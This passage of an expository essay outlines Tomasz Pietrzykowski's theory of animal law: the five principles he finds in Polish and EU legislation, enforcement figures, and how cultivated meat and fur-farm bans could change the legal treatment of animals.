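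The argument from fallibility is a good reason to make every human being a person. It does not show that a human's pain should count for more than a similar pain in a dog, let alone that human convenience should outweigh the dog's pain. Pietrzykowski denies that any metaphysical property makes humans more valuable than other creatures, so giving human interests extra weight would need a separate defence.

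### The principles of animal law and the change to come

In *Foundations of Animal Law*, Pietrzykowski also identifies five principles in existing Polish, EU and other European legislation. He distinguishes them from the moral demands that campaigners often call principles.

The first principle protects animal life, but weakly. Since 2011 Polish law has prohibited killing animals except in listed cases, but the list includes slaughter, hunting and fishing, so the prohibition covers little more than killing on a whim or out of cruelty. The principle of animal welfare is stronger. When an animal can go on living only in severe pain, the law favors ending its life, whereas most legal systems put human life before freedom from suffering.

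Another principle gives special protection to animals closer to humans. The EU bans trade in dog and cat fur because Europeans see these animals as pets, and it allows experiments on great apes only in exceptional cases. A rabbit's protection can depend on whether it was born at a registered laboratory breeder. Pietrzykowski says that closeness to humans is largely irrelevant in an ethics based on sentience, and that the preference may be a form of species chauvinism. His own preference for humans can be criticized on similar grounds, although he can defend part of it as a precaution.

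Under the principle of double responsibility, keepers are responsible for their own animals, while public bodies and charities share responsibility for animals in general. In Poland, for example, a charity can remove an animal from an abusive owner. The last principle is relative respect for the economic and cultural reasons for exploiting animals. The EU treaty article that recognises animals as sentient also protects religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

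The right to be taken into account would make the most difference to this last principle. At present, legislators decide in advance which uses of animals are acceptable and make them exceptions to the rules on life and welfare. Under Pietrzykowski's proposal, someone could ask a court to test each exception. Enforcement would still be a problem. Polish police recorded just over 2,000 crimes against animals a year by the time he wrote the book, up from about 500 two decades earlier, but only about a fifth of cases led to an indictment.

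Pietrzykowski nevertheless expects technological change to bring about one of the greatest revolutions in the history of human relations with exploited animals. Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, is an obvious candidate. Once people can get the same product without harming an animal, the harm is no longer unavoidable, so a practice that used to pass his test fails it without any change in the law. Politics could delay this shift. Italy, for example, banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in 2023. Change can also come without new technology or a new legal status for animals. In 2025, Poland passed an ordinary statute to close its fur farms by the end of 2033.

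Pietrzykowski spoke on the subject to a general audience at Trieste Next on 27 September 2026. The question in the programme was what should follow for the law if a newborn chick can tell consonant from dissonant sounds. On his theory, the finding would make little difference to the chick's status, because he already considers birds sentient. It might add to the interests that people would have to take into account.
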